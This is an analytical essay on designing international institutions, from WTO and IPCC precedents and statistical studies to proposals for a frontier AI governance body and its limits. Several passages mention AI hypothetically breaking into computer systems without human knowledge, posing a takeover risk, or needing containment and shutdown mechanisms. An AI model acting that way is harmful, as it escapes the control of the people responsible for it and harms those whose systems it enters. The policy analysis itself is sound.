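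The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. Two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one, whose term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued the US block on appointments, and some 130 WTO members have repeatedly asked, without success, to begin filling the seats. In 2022 ministers promised a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed that date.

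World Trade Organization panels still hear cases, but their rulings cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case about nickel exports, and the United States did it a month later in a case about its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States had blocked appointments because it objected to some of the Appellate Body's rulings, but the vacancies also let governments avoid panel rulings on unrelated subjects.

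The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, using a clause that the WTO's founders had included for other purposes. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, and the arrangement now covers more than 50 WTO members, counting EU states separately. It has decided very few cases. The United States, which caused the problem, has stayed out, so the arrangement does not preserve appeals in disputes with it.

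### Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line

The IPCC's members are governments, but scientists write its reports. A full report can run to thousands of pages, and governments accept the chapters without going through each sentence. Most officials and journalists read the short summary for policymakers instead. Delegates and authors meet for a week or more to review that summary line by line, and every government present has to agree to the wording.

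The authors may refuse any change that would contradict the underlying chapters, so a government that objects to a finding cannot replace it with a false one. When neither side gives way, they usually make the wording vaguer or drop the sentence.

This procedure makes it almost impossible for the IPCC to prescribe policy in its summaries, since some government would object. Its authors have learned to write conditionally. A 2018 special report stated that in scenarios which keep warming to about 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The report did not tell anyone to adopt those targets, but many governments and companies adopted net zero by 2050, so a body that does not prescribe policy can still have a great deal of influence. The UN's AI panel has a similarly worded mandate, though no government approves the text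 of its reports.

Summaries can lose content in the approval sessions. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed summary figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Some governments feared that the groupings would be used against them in treaty talks. Governments also cut a section on international cooperation by about three-quarters. One of its lead authors, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, complained publicly that delegates with a stake in the climate negotiations had been editing an assessment of those negotiations. The deleted material remained in the full report, where far fewer people would see it.

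The process is also slow. More than eight years passed between the IPCC's overall synthesis reports of November 2014 and March 2023, although most of that time went on writing and review rather than approval. The last session overran by two days, and some delegates from poorer countries had to catch flights before it ended. AI changes too fast for reports this far apart to stay useful, as they do in the slower-moving field of climate science.

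In return, governments find it harder to dismiss findings they have approved, though they can still decline to act on them. Two months after approving the 1.5°C summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

### Restraining a body or disabling it

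The methods governments used in these four cases differ in who can use them and how they affect the rest of the body's work.

| Means | Case | Who can use it | Effect on the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to new powers | IAEA protocol | Each state, for itself | Continues under the older agreement |
| Vote on new tasks | OPCW, 2018 | More than a third of those voting can block | Continues |
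| Budget | OPCW, 2018 | More than a third of those voting, or a large contributor that does not pay | Depends on whether they cut one programme or everything |
| Approval of text | IPCC | Any member, one sentence at a time | Continues, more slowly |
| Appointments by consensus | WTO | Any member | Stops once too few people remain |

Consent is the gentlest of these because it lets a state refuse a new power without depriving the others of it. It gives poor protection against a state with something to hide. A vote protects the majority from the staff, but a minority has to win over another third or more of the voters, and Russia never did so at the OPCW. Russia's opposition may still have had some effect, if the sponsors confined the main task to Syria to keep enough votes.

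Members can restrain an organisation by refusing to fund one new programme, which leaves the others running. A large contributor that stops paying can disable it, because every programme suffers. Withholding money works best as a threat, and only when the organisation believes the threat. The OPCW's staff had little reason to worry after the 2018 budget vote showed that the opponents were too few to block the money.

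Blocking appointments disabled the whole Appellate Body because Washington could not aim the block at particular rulings. The block was a nuisance in 2017, but by the end of 2019 it had closed the court without any further decision by Washington or anybody else. A disagreement at the IPCC leads only to the loss of a sentence, whereas the WTO's founders had set rules under which a disagreement over appointments could eventually shut down the whole court.

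The drafters of the WTO's rules could have let judges stay in office until members chose successors, or let a large majority of members choose after a few months of deadlock. Either rule would have kept the court open, but neither would have resolved the American complaint. If the United States had been unable to block judges, it might have ignored their rulings or left the WTO.

The founders had also left dissatisfied governments with few milder remedies. A losing country could not stop a ruling from taking effect, and correcting the judges' interpretation required a majority that nobody could assemble. Allowing perhaps a third of the members to send a single ruling back for reconsideration might have reduced some of the anger, but it would also have let governments put pressure on judges in live cases. We cannot know whether this would have satisfied the United States. It rejected Walker's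 draft, but by then the quarrel had lasted more than a decade.

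## Statistical comparisons of organisations and constitution-making

Large samples include the uneventful bodies that case histories tend to leave out, but the main datasets end between 2004 and 2018, before governments founded any of today's AI bodies.

### Who takes part at the start

*When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) studies 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. It scores the drafting, debate and ratification of each one as decreed from above, mixed, or open to broad participation by ordinary citizens. Drafting includes the choice of drafters, so it is the stage closest to convening. The study then compares the scores with two indices of democracy over the following ten years. On one index, Polity, which runs from −10 to +10, democracy rose after 73 of the constitutions and fell or stayed the same after 45, but on the other it rose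 after 51 and fell after 72.

The study estimates the gain from open drafting at about 2.2 Polity points in the first three years and 3.2 in the next three. Most of its estimates for debate and ratification could not be distinguished from zero, although ratification did show an effect on the second index after eight to ten years. Democracy improved in 82% of the cases with open drafting, but in 45% of those where the public had a real say only later. The study concludes that later consultation is unlikely to make up for a closed start. Elster, by contrast, had argued that the public matters most at ratification.

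Their ranking of the stages is less certain than they suggest, and debate may matter as much as drafting. Only 17 constitutions had open drafting, and missing data left fewer than 80 cases for the statistical tests. In the first three years, the estimated effect of debate was about half that of drafting, but the gap between the two was smaller than the standard error of the debate estimate alone.

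It is also unclear whether open drafting makes a country more democratic. A government that already intends to democratise is more likely to let citizens into the drafting, so openness may reflect that intention without changing the result. The study tried to get around this by using general strikes before the drafting to predict how open it would be. That works only if strikes affect democracy solely through the making of the constitution, which is hard to believe, since a general strike can also bring down a government.

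Eisenstadt and Maboudi, who co-wrote the 2015 article, revised its finding in *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019). They examined 195 constitutions and separated popular participation from the inclusion of different groups. When they considered both, inclusion was what mattered. They cite Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014 as cases where democracy improved with high inclusion and low participation, although the 2015 article had used both countries as examples of an open process. A rival study, *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018), covers constitutions adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015. It also attributes democratic improvement to inclusive agreements among political leaders, especially in a constitution's early years.

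Political inclusion fits the case histories better than public participation does. No party controlled the assembly in Colombia. In Venezuela, one movement held more than 90% of the seats, and two popular votes did not restrain it.

The 2015 result is much weaker evidence about whether ratification limits drafters. The sample contains only constitutions that took effect, so a study built the same way would leave out Chile's two rejected drafts. It would also miss anything drafters left out because they expected voters to reject it. All these studies measure democracy within a country, so they offer only a loose analogy for choosing which states to invite to a conference.

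### Broad purposes and later growth

International judges have tended to find more implied powers where an organisation's purposes are broad, and political scientists have tried to measure whether such organisations grow more. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 international organisations on two kinds of authority for each year from 1950, or from their founding, to 2010. *Delegation* is authority that member states hand to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts. *Pooling* is authority that states exercise jointly, so that no single government can block a decision.

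Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A theory of international organization*, use these data to explain why some organisations take on new subjects. Some founding treaties set a specific task, while others commit members to an open-ended aim, such as regional integration, and leave the details for later. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks find that organisations with open-ended aims tend to add subjects over time, while task-specific ones mostly keep to their field. They attribute this to a sense of community among the members, which makes governments more willing to sign an open-ended treaty. The *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019) also tests rival explanations, such as trade between the members.

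An organisation with a narrow purpose can still have strong powers. *Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) compares 72 organisations as they stood in 2010 and finds that those with general purposes tend to delegate more, while task-specific ones tend to pool more. Governments seem readier to accept being outvoted when they know what the votes will be about. The IAEA's history is consistent with this, since its inspection powers grew a great deal but its inspectors still look for nuclear material.

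The main difficulty is that governments that trust each other may both write a broad mandate and agree to extend it later, so the wording may have caused little of the growth. A vague mandate might produce deadlock among rival governments instead, as it has in the plastics talks. The scores are also based on written rules, so they would not change if an organisation gained influence by redefining a term, as the UN refugee agency did with "refugee".

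If the argument about community is right, a frontier AI body that included both the United States and China would probably start with a specific task and add new subjects slowly. Its members would have more reason to worry about the body gaining new powers within that task than about it expanding into other subjects.

### Organisations that design other organisations

Governments often have help designing international organisations. In a random sample of intergovernmental organisations, officials of existing international bodies contributed to the design of 65%, according to Global Policy's *An Abdication of Global Governance?*.

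The political scientist Tana Johnson argues that international staff weaken governments' control over new organisations. According to Earth System Governance's profile *Tana Johnson*, her 2014 book shows that these staff try to insulate new organisations from government interference. They might, for example, give a new body income that no single government can withhold. Busby's (2015) review of the book, *Are states losing control to IOs?*, adds that existing organisations try to shape new ones to their own advantage.

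But the 65% figure measures how often staff took part, which could mean anything from commenting on a draft to writing it. Governments also turn to international staff when they lack expertise, which is when they are most likely to want an independent body, so some of the freedom that Johnson attributes to the staff may be freedom that governments meant to give. She also acknowledges in *Organizational Progeny* that international officials are probably under more explicit state control than any other non-state participants in global governance.

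The case histories give mixed support. The IAEA's staff decided which powers they already had and which needed new consent, and this gave them considerable influence over their own mandate. At the OPCW, however, Britain and its allies proposed the new power to name those responsible for attacks.

### End dates, exits and dispute procedures

Most agreements in a random sample of 234 from the UN's treaty collection have a fixed duration, Koremenos (2016) finds in *(Re)discovering the continent*. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. Over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have a fixed duration. The sample runs from 1925 to 2004, and more than two-thirds of the agreements date from 1970 to 1999 (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*).

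In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 70% of the 234 agreements let a member withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its duties in difficult circumstances. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. About half have a procedure for settling disputes, according to *Dispute resolution provisions* (2016), another chapter of the same book. Human rights agreements are about twice as likely as environmental agreements to have one.

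Koremenos finds that governments set end dates when they are unsure how an agreement will work out or who will gain from it, and refer disputes to a third party when members have strong incentives to cheat. In the 1962 coffee agreement, Brazil wanted to keep its large export quota, while African producers expected to grow. A time limit let both sides sign, and by 1983 renegotiation had cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8%.

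Frontier AI is at least as uncertain as the coffee market, so governments would be following normal practice if they asked for an end date. An end date might also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate, though this may be partly because permanent agreements deal with harder subjects.

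An end date is a less reliable way to end an agreement or a body. Koremenos points out that another fixed-term agreement often follows the first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, over the objections of the United States and the Soviet Union, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The Security Council's committee on weapons of mass destruction also outlived its two-year limit. Colombia's assembly stopped on time, but it had a single task to finish, whereas a standing organisation has staff, budgets and members that still want its services.

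The sample's main weakness here is that most of these agreements create no organisation, and many are between two countries. It also includes only treaties that entered into force, so it omits any that failed because governments could not agree on an end date or an inspection clause. The presence of a clause also does not show whether anyone has used it.

### Active, dormant and dissolved organisations

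Many organisations do less than their founders intended. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52% are alive, 38% are "zombies" and 10% are effectively dead. An organisation counts as alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its mandate. A zombie keeps its offices open and meets fairly regularly but achieves little of what it was set up to do. Cooperation in Central Asia went through five names in about 20 years but removed few barriers to trade.

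Gray argues that organisations stay active if they can attract good staff and let them make policy. The independence that keeps an organisation useful also makes it harder for its founders to control. The causation could run the other way, because talented people prefer to work for organisations that already function. Deciding what counts as "progress" also requires judgement, and findings about economic organisations may not apply to scientific panels or inspectorates.

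Gray also notes that some organisations fail at their original task and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, did little for trade but intervened in Liberia's civil war in 1990 and developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. A stalled first mandate can therefore lead an organisation to drift with its member governments' support.

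Outright closure is more common over longer periods. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 no longer existed by 2015. It also found that states often create a new organisation when they could reform an old one, and that organisations with large and varied memberships are more likely to survive. A follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Major organisations are more likely to survive than minor ones, though *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts 21 that have died since 1815.

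These figures cover two centuries of wars and collapsed empires, so they are a poor forecast for an organisation founded in 2027. Survival is also a weak test of success. A large membership may protect an organisation partly because its members cannot agree to close it.

The conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of members leaves, but that they tend to survive the exit of a dominant regional power. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. Regional organisations are an imperfect guide to a frontier AI body, because that body could lose access to most of the leading developers if the United States left.

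Critics accused most of the bodies in the case histories of doing too much, while nearly half of Gray's organisations do too little or nothing. But she classifies organisations as a whole, which can obscure the failure of one part. The WTO would presumably count as alive because it still holds meetings and issues rulings, although its Appellate Body has had no members since 2020.

### How selection can reverse a result

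A useful limit can look harmful if founders mostly limit the bodies they distrust. Suppose governments create 200 bodies and distrust 100 of them. They put strict limits on 80 of the distrusted bodies and 20 of the trusted ones. Suppose also that strict limits halve the risk of overstepping, from 60% to 30% for distrusted bodies and from 10% to 5% for trusted ones. On average, 25% of the strictly limited bodies would then overstep, compared with 20% of the others.

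| Bodies that overstep | Strict limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Trusted | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that strict limits make overstepping more likely. Comparing each body only with others that their founders trusted equally would give the right answer, but few founding texts record how much the founders trusted the new body. Researchers can use substitutes, such as past conflicts between the members, but these may capture only part of the distrust.

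The studies above record democracy scores, formal authority, treaty clauses, staff involvement and survival, but none directly measures whether a body obeyed its mandate. An organisation can exceed its mandate without any change in its formal powers, and it can also gain authority lawfully, as the IAEA did when states accepted its new protocol.

A direct study would have to list the limits in each founding text and judge whether the body had kept to them. Governments still disagree about whether the OPCW broke its limits in 2018, so independent researchers might disagree as well. Deadlines and voting thresholds would be much easier to check. But constitutional conventions kept to those limits most reliably, so a study confined to them would probably overstate how effective limits are.

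## Proposals for a stronger frontier AI body, tested against the evidence

Proposals for a stronger body range from a one-page appeal by heads of government to a plan for a month-long convention on almost everything advanced AI might change. Most give more detail on what the body should do than on what could stop it.

### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway's appeal of 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution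 that can set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last request is cautious, because exploring an institution commits nobody to creating one, and a body could "enable verification" just by publishing test methods for others to use. News reports made the institution sound stronger. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes one that sets binding standards and carries out checks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that it would verify compliance. If governments ever negotiate from this request, they could argue over its meaning, as they have over the "full life cycle" of plastic.

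Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, and the others include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, but none are in Latin America. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed, and Stanciuc noted that Japan and India were also missing. The signatories therefore have no veto in the Council and little direct authority over the companies that build the most capable models.

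InfoCom reported that Stubb hopes growing support will eventually bring in the United States and China, and that he argues some safeguards would serve both countries. Although several AI executives had called for a slowdown or a pause that month, he and Støre chose not to ask for one, which made the appeal easier to sign. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, could present his support as a way to benefit from AI while guarding against risks that cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

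### What the Call has led to

Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it was launched, Asianet Newsable reported. Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Paris Call, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Finnish and Norwegian appeal among the efforts it builds on.

The Paris text is more specific about companies. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the text is much weaker on institutions. Signatories do not request a new one, and the closest they come is a promise to explore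 whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

Counts of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both counted six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and Macron later gave a total of 18 leaders. The declaration stayed open for signature, which may explain the difference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

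France and Britain have endorsed a text that mentions the Call favourably but leaves out its proposal for an institution. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Finland and Norway gained support from larger powers, but for a text that placed weaker demands on governments.

Norway also has a route into the G20 through Britain, which will set the group's agenda in 2027. On 12 November, Norway's digital minister and Britain's AI minister agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other in international forums, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Given Britain's G20 role, this could matter more than a few more signatures, but the ministers only stated an intention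 and did not mention a new institution.

### A body for containment and incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request, for an international body for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep an eventually public registry of significant security incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, adds that the scientists want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

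The scientists argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. They asked developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work towards a more formal regime. This order makes sense because a company can disconnect a test machine in an afternoon, without waiting the years it takes to agree a treaty.

A body with these two tasks would be easier to keep to its mandate than the institution in the Call. Outsiders could check whether it had published a standard or added an incident to the registry, and it would have no obvious reason to take up copyright or employment. Its staff would still have some influence, since they would presumably decide which incidents count as "significant". The meaning of "containment" could also expand. A standard for test machines might come to cover staff vetting, then data centre design, and then whether a company may train a model that nobody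 knows how to contain.

Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and a government that already distrusts the panel could use his signature to argue that he has chosen a side. He was free to sign the letter because the rule against prescribing policy covers the panel's report.

### MacAskill's convention

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a plan for a convention on what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His note for the research organisation Forethought is work in progress, and he does not currently plan to continue the research.

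First, governments would agree in advance on a threshold for the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country is far more powerful than the rest. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see what is coming and delegates can use capable AI to help them deliberate.

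The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month when the panel announced the crossing, and would hold the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. These delegates would "provide input", but the United States would probably make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the UN, where he says the Americans wrote almost all of the Charter.

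The delegates would draft a series of treaties. MacAskill gives ten example subjects, including limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in the oceans and space, the protection of democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people, and rights for digital beings. The tenth is any issue nobody has thought of yet.

He expects a fixed starting point to turn a gradual process into a single event that politicians and campaigners could prepare for. He also thinks a month's pause might be politically possible where a longer one is not, and the delegates could extend it if they needed more time.

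### MacAskill's objections and replies

MacAskill raises the objection that a leading United States would have little reason to pause. He replies that a pause would lower the risk that rivals steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. He adds that political leaders may fear an upheaval that could remove them from power, and that a one-month pause would do the United States little harm if its lead is longer than that. He accepts that the plan might fail if the lead is only a few months.

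MacAskill's reply is more persuasive about the United States than about China. The American government is willing to convene other countries when it can set the agenda, as it would here. China would have to stop its laboratories and let others verify that it had done so before it knew what the treaties would contain, in return for a chance to comment. In 1946 the Soviet Union faced a similar offer from a country with a technological lead, and refused to open its territory first. MacAskill thinks rivals would gain more from joint treaties than from aggression, but a rival could also reject both.

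The pause also requires a method of verification before the convention has drafted any treaty on verification. Outsiders might see that a large data centre was using much less electricity, but they could not tell from this whether the machines still running were serving customers or training a model. A country with no frontier developer would meet the condition without doing anything, so the admission rule matters mainly for China and perhaps a few others.

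Another objection is that the treaties would have no force, because the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill answers that it might comply anyway, and that the delegates could build in guarantees, such as a rule that only an international project may develop AI further. The second answer is better because such a rule would change who controls the technology. But the United States would have to give up, during the convention, the same advantage that was supposed to make a short pause acceptable.

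He also concedes that the plan works best if the explosion takes months or a few years. If it took only days, the delegates would arrive too late, unless governments had already agreed that the pause would start automatically. If it took decades, ordinary politics could cope, though he sees little harm in holding the convention anyway. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the note also appeared, asked what would happen if no explosion came. Governments might wait for the announcement while the dangers from gradual progress accumulated, or the experts might mistake a benchmark result for an explosion and announce one.

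### Could anyone limit a convention on ten subjects?

The list of subjects would hardly limit this convention, because the tenth item covers anything the other nine omit. The experts' announcement also starts the pause, so whoever appoints the panel would partly control when the convention meets. MacAskill does not say who would appoint it.

The one-month deadline is a clearer limit, and constitutional conventions have respected deadlines better than restrictions on subject matter. But MacAskill sees the possibility of an extension as an advantage. Extending the convention would also extend the American pause, so the US government has a strong reason to keep that decision for itself rather than leave it to the delegates.

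Too little time would probably be a bigger problem than excessive powers. Ten subjects in 30 days leaves three days for each. The diplomats who wrote the Antarctic Treaty needed over six weeks for one subject, after about 60 preparatory meetings. MacAskill expects much of the drafting to happen in advance, as it often does before a constitutional convention. That would make the schedule more realistic, but it weakens his case for waiting, because the early drafters would lack the better AI assistance and clearer view of events that he wants the delegates to have.

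The convener could control the convention by limiting what it may produce. Delegates could discuss all ten subjects together but write a separate treaty on each, which governments would accept or refuse one at a time. A dispute over digital beings would then not hold up a treaty on weapons. MacAskill considers splitting the subjects into separate conventions but rejects the idea because the subjects affect one another. Separate ratification would preserve the joint discussion but make bargains across subjects harder. A country that gave way on space resources in return for limits on AI would want both treaties to take effect together or not at all.

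The convention could only draft treaties, so it could not bind a state that refused to ratify them. Its broad agenda is therefore more likely to produce deadlock or vague texts than a runaway world government. The danger would be greater if the delegates created a permanent organisation with an equally broad purpose, because courts have interpreted broad purposes generously.

### Treaties built on computing power

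MacAskill leaves the threshold to experts. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a threshold based on *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under their conditional AI safety treaty, a developer that wanted to exceed a set amount would have to undergo audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

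Compute is a useful basis for a treaty threshold because people can count it. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But the compute needed for a given ability can fall as methods improve. If it halved every year and a treaty required audits above 10²⁶ operations, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth as many, and avoid the audits. Somebody would have to lower the threshold regularly, and whoever could do that would control the scope of the treaty.

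The institutes are the larger weakness. The existing network has no Chinese member and coordinates tests among institutes that answer to their own governments. A treaty could give them new powers, but each government would first have to pass a law letting its institute stop a company. It would also have to accept that foreign institutes might judge its leading company's model unsafe.

Haydn Belfield, a British AI policy researcher, also starts from compute in his 2025 proposal, but he adds a way to pressure countries that stay out. He proposes four institutions. Countries would regulate large training runs at home, and an International AI Agency, equivalent to the IAEA, would harmonise and monitor these rules. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The United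 States and its allies would train the most advanced models in partnership with companies.

Belfield's plan comes closest to solving the problem of a country that refuses to join. Treaty law protects such a country from duties it has not accepted, but does not entitle it to chips. The plan works only while the suppliers stay united and no rival can make comparable chips. Certification would also give the agency a great deal of power, since refusing to certify a country could shut down its AI industry. A country denied certification would have good reason to suspect bias if the same alliance supplied the chips, dominated the agency and ran the leading AI project.

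### A framework convention and another Philadelphia

In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. Governments would first agree on general aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. They would then negotiate protocols with more specific duties. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol on particular chemicals two years later.

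This design suits governments that fear conceding too much at the start. A country can join the convention and refuse a protocol, much as it can keep its basic agreement with the IAEA and decline the Additional Protocol. The ozone example makes the design look somewhat better than it is, however. Governments also agreed on a framework for climate change in 1992, and they are still arguing over how much each should do. Letting every country join does not make that question easier to settle. The three general aims are also broad enough to support almost any later addition.

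Rufo Guerreschi, who founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, proposes that a small group of states start an intergovernmental constituent assembly and invite the rest to join, modelled on the US constitutional process that led from Annapolis to Philadelphia. The assembly would design a strong global organisation for AI. The proposal is meant to avoid the vetoes that slow treaty talks, since no single state could block the result.

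Philadelphia is a good precedent for beginning with a few willing states, but not for binding unwilling ones, because the nine-state rule worked only among states that ratified. An AI assembly that completed its treaty without the United States or China would be like a union without its two largest members, and it would have no federal market big enough to make them reconsider. The Baruch Plan, after which Guerreschi's coalition is named, ran into the same problem when the Soviet Union vetoed it.

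### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who would call it | Who could take part | Agenda | What could stop it going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | UN member states | Undecided | Standards, verification and meetings at thresholds | Undecided |
| Scientists' letter | Governments | Undecided | Containment and incidents involving cyber-capable AI | The narrow subject |
| MacAskill | United States | States that verifiably pause | Ten subjects, including unforeseen ones | The one-month limit; ratification |
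| Conditional treaty | States willing to join | Parties, through their safety institutes | Training above a compute threshold | The threshold; each state's consent |
| Belfield | United States and allies | States with certified rules, for chip imports | Regulation, chips and joint development | The governments that control chip supplies |
| Framework convention | States willing to negotiate | All states | Benefits, risks and decisions about AI's future | Separate consent to each protocol |
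| Guerreschi | A small group of states | Any state that joins | A founding treaty for a strong AI organisation | Ratification |

The plans with the clearest powers depend most on the United States. Finland could call the conference that the Centre's researchers propose, but only the US government could order the pause that MacAskill wants, and Belfield's chip agreement would be weak without the United States. The Call, by contrast, has many supporters partly because its terms are not yet settled.

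### The case against a stronger body

Sceptics first object that a country would lose control over a technology on which its economy and defence may depend. Its voters could not remove an international agency's officials. The country would have consented to a treaty, but international organisations can acquire implied powers that their treaties do not mention, and most members have no court in which to challenge those powers. The "drift" that an American official might worry about has happened in other organisations.

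A related worry about central control is that a single agency could impose the same mistake everywhere. If each country regulates AI separately, a bad rule does limited damage and other countries can learn from it. Anyone who wanted to suppress competitors or hold on to power would also have a strong reason to seek control of an agency that could stop any company's training run. One alternative that accounts for this concern is to spread the AI supply chain across many countries so that none gains a large lead. MacAskill finds this idea interesting and compatible with his convention.

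Rivals could also capture the body. China and Russia have many partners in the UN, and in November 2026 a majority in committee approved Russia's AI text over the objections of most Western governments. If every country had an equal vote, a coalition of countries with no frontier developers could set rules that burden American companies and spare Chinese ones, or the reverse. Inspectors might pass on what they learned in a laboratory. Companies could also capture the body, since they employ many of the people who understand the models well enough to judge them.

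The last complaint is that negotiations take too long. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said companies would carry on undisturbed during years of talks, cash.ch reported. In his view, society is losing control of the companies that make AI, and governments could restrain them now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has also said the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI, according to Report.

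### Replies to the sceptics

The sovereignty objection is weak against a body that can only convene and report, because a member gives up little and can leave. It is much stronger against Belfield's plan, under which a country could refuse but would then lose its chips. Supporters can reply that countries without frontier developers have already lost some control, since an American or Chinese model can harm them and they have no say in how its developer tests it. An international body might give a country like Barbados more influence over its own affairs, though it would probably give the United States less.

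Founders can lower the risk of central control by separating standard-setting from enforcement. An agency could publish containment standards and leave national regulators to apply them, so that no single official could stop every laboratory. This gives up some protection, because a government could apply the standards leniently to a company it favours.

The objection about capture is harder to answer. Giving the United States and China a veto would reassure both but let either protect its own companies. Equal voting would prevent this but reassure neither country. Caps on nationality, like those on the UN panel, help with expert posts but don't affect votes among governments. The best available protection may be to give the body little worth capturing, which also limits the good it can do.

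Governments have sometimes reached international agreements quickly. Canada's landmine process took 14 months, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after President Bush called for it. But Canada's process went ahead without the main military powers, and the United States backed the resolution. A frontier AI treaty that included both the United States and China would probably take longer than either.

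Spielkamp is right that governments should not wait for a treaty to enforce their laws. They can enforce laws while they negotiate, and Paris signatories such as France already apply the AI Act. But enforcement has limits. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which prosecutors would have difficulty proving if an AI agent broke into a system without anyone's knowledge. A court in Nairobi would also struggle to imprison an executive in San Francisco. Countries without the EU's large market need cooperation more than the EU does, which may help explain why Kenya's president signed the Call even though the EU already has the AI Act.

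### An illustration: a mandate for "when capability thresholds are crossed"

The following mandate is an invented example. It turns the Call's phrase about convening states into rules that a small treaty could contain.

1. **Task.** The parties meet when an AI system crosses the threshold in clause 2, to share evidence and consider a response.
2. **Threshold.** A system crosses the threshold if, without human help, it breaks into at least half of 200 defended test networks.
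3. **Certification.** Nine independent evaluators, at most two from any country, certify a crossing by six votes. If a developer in a party's territory withholds test results for 30 days, the evaluators treat its system as having crossed.
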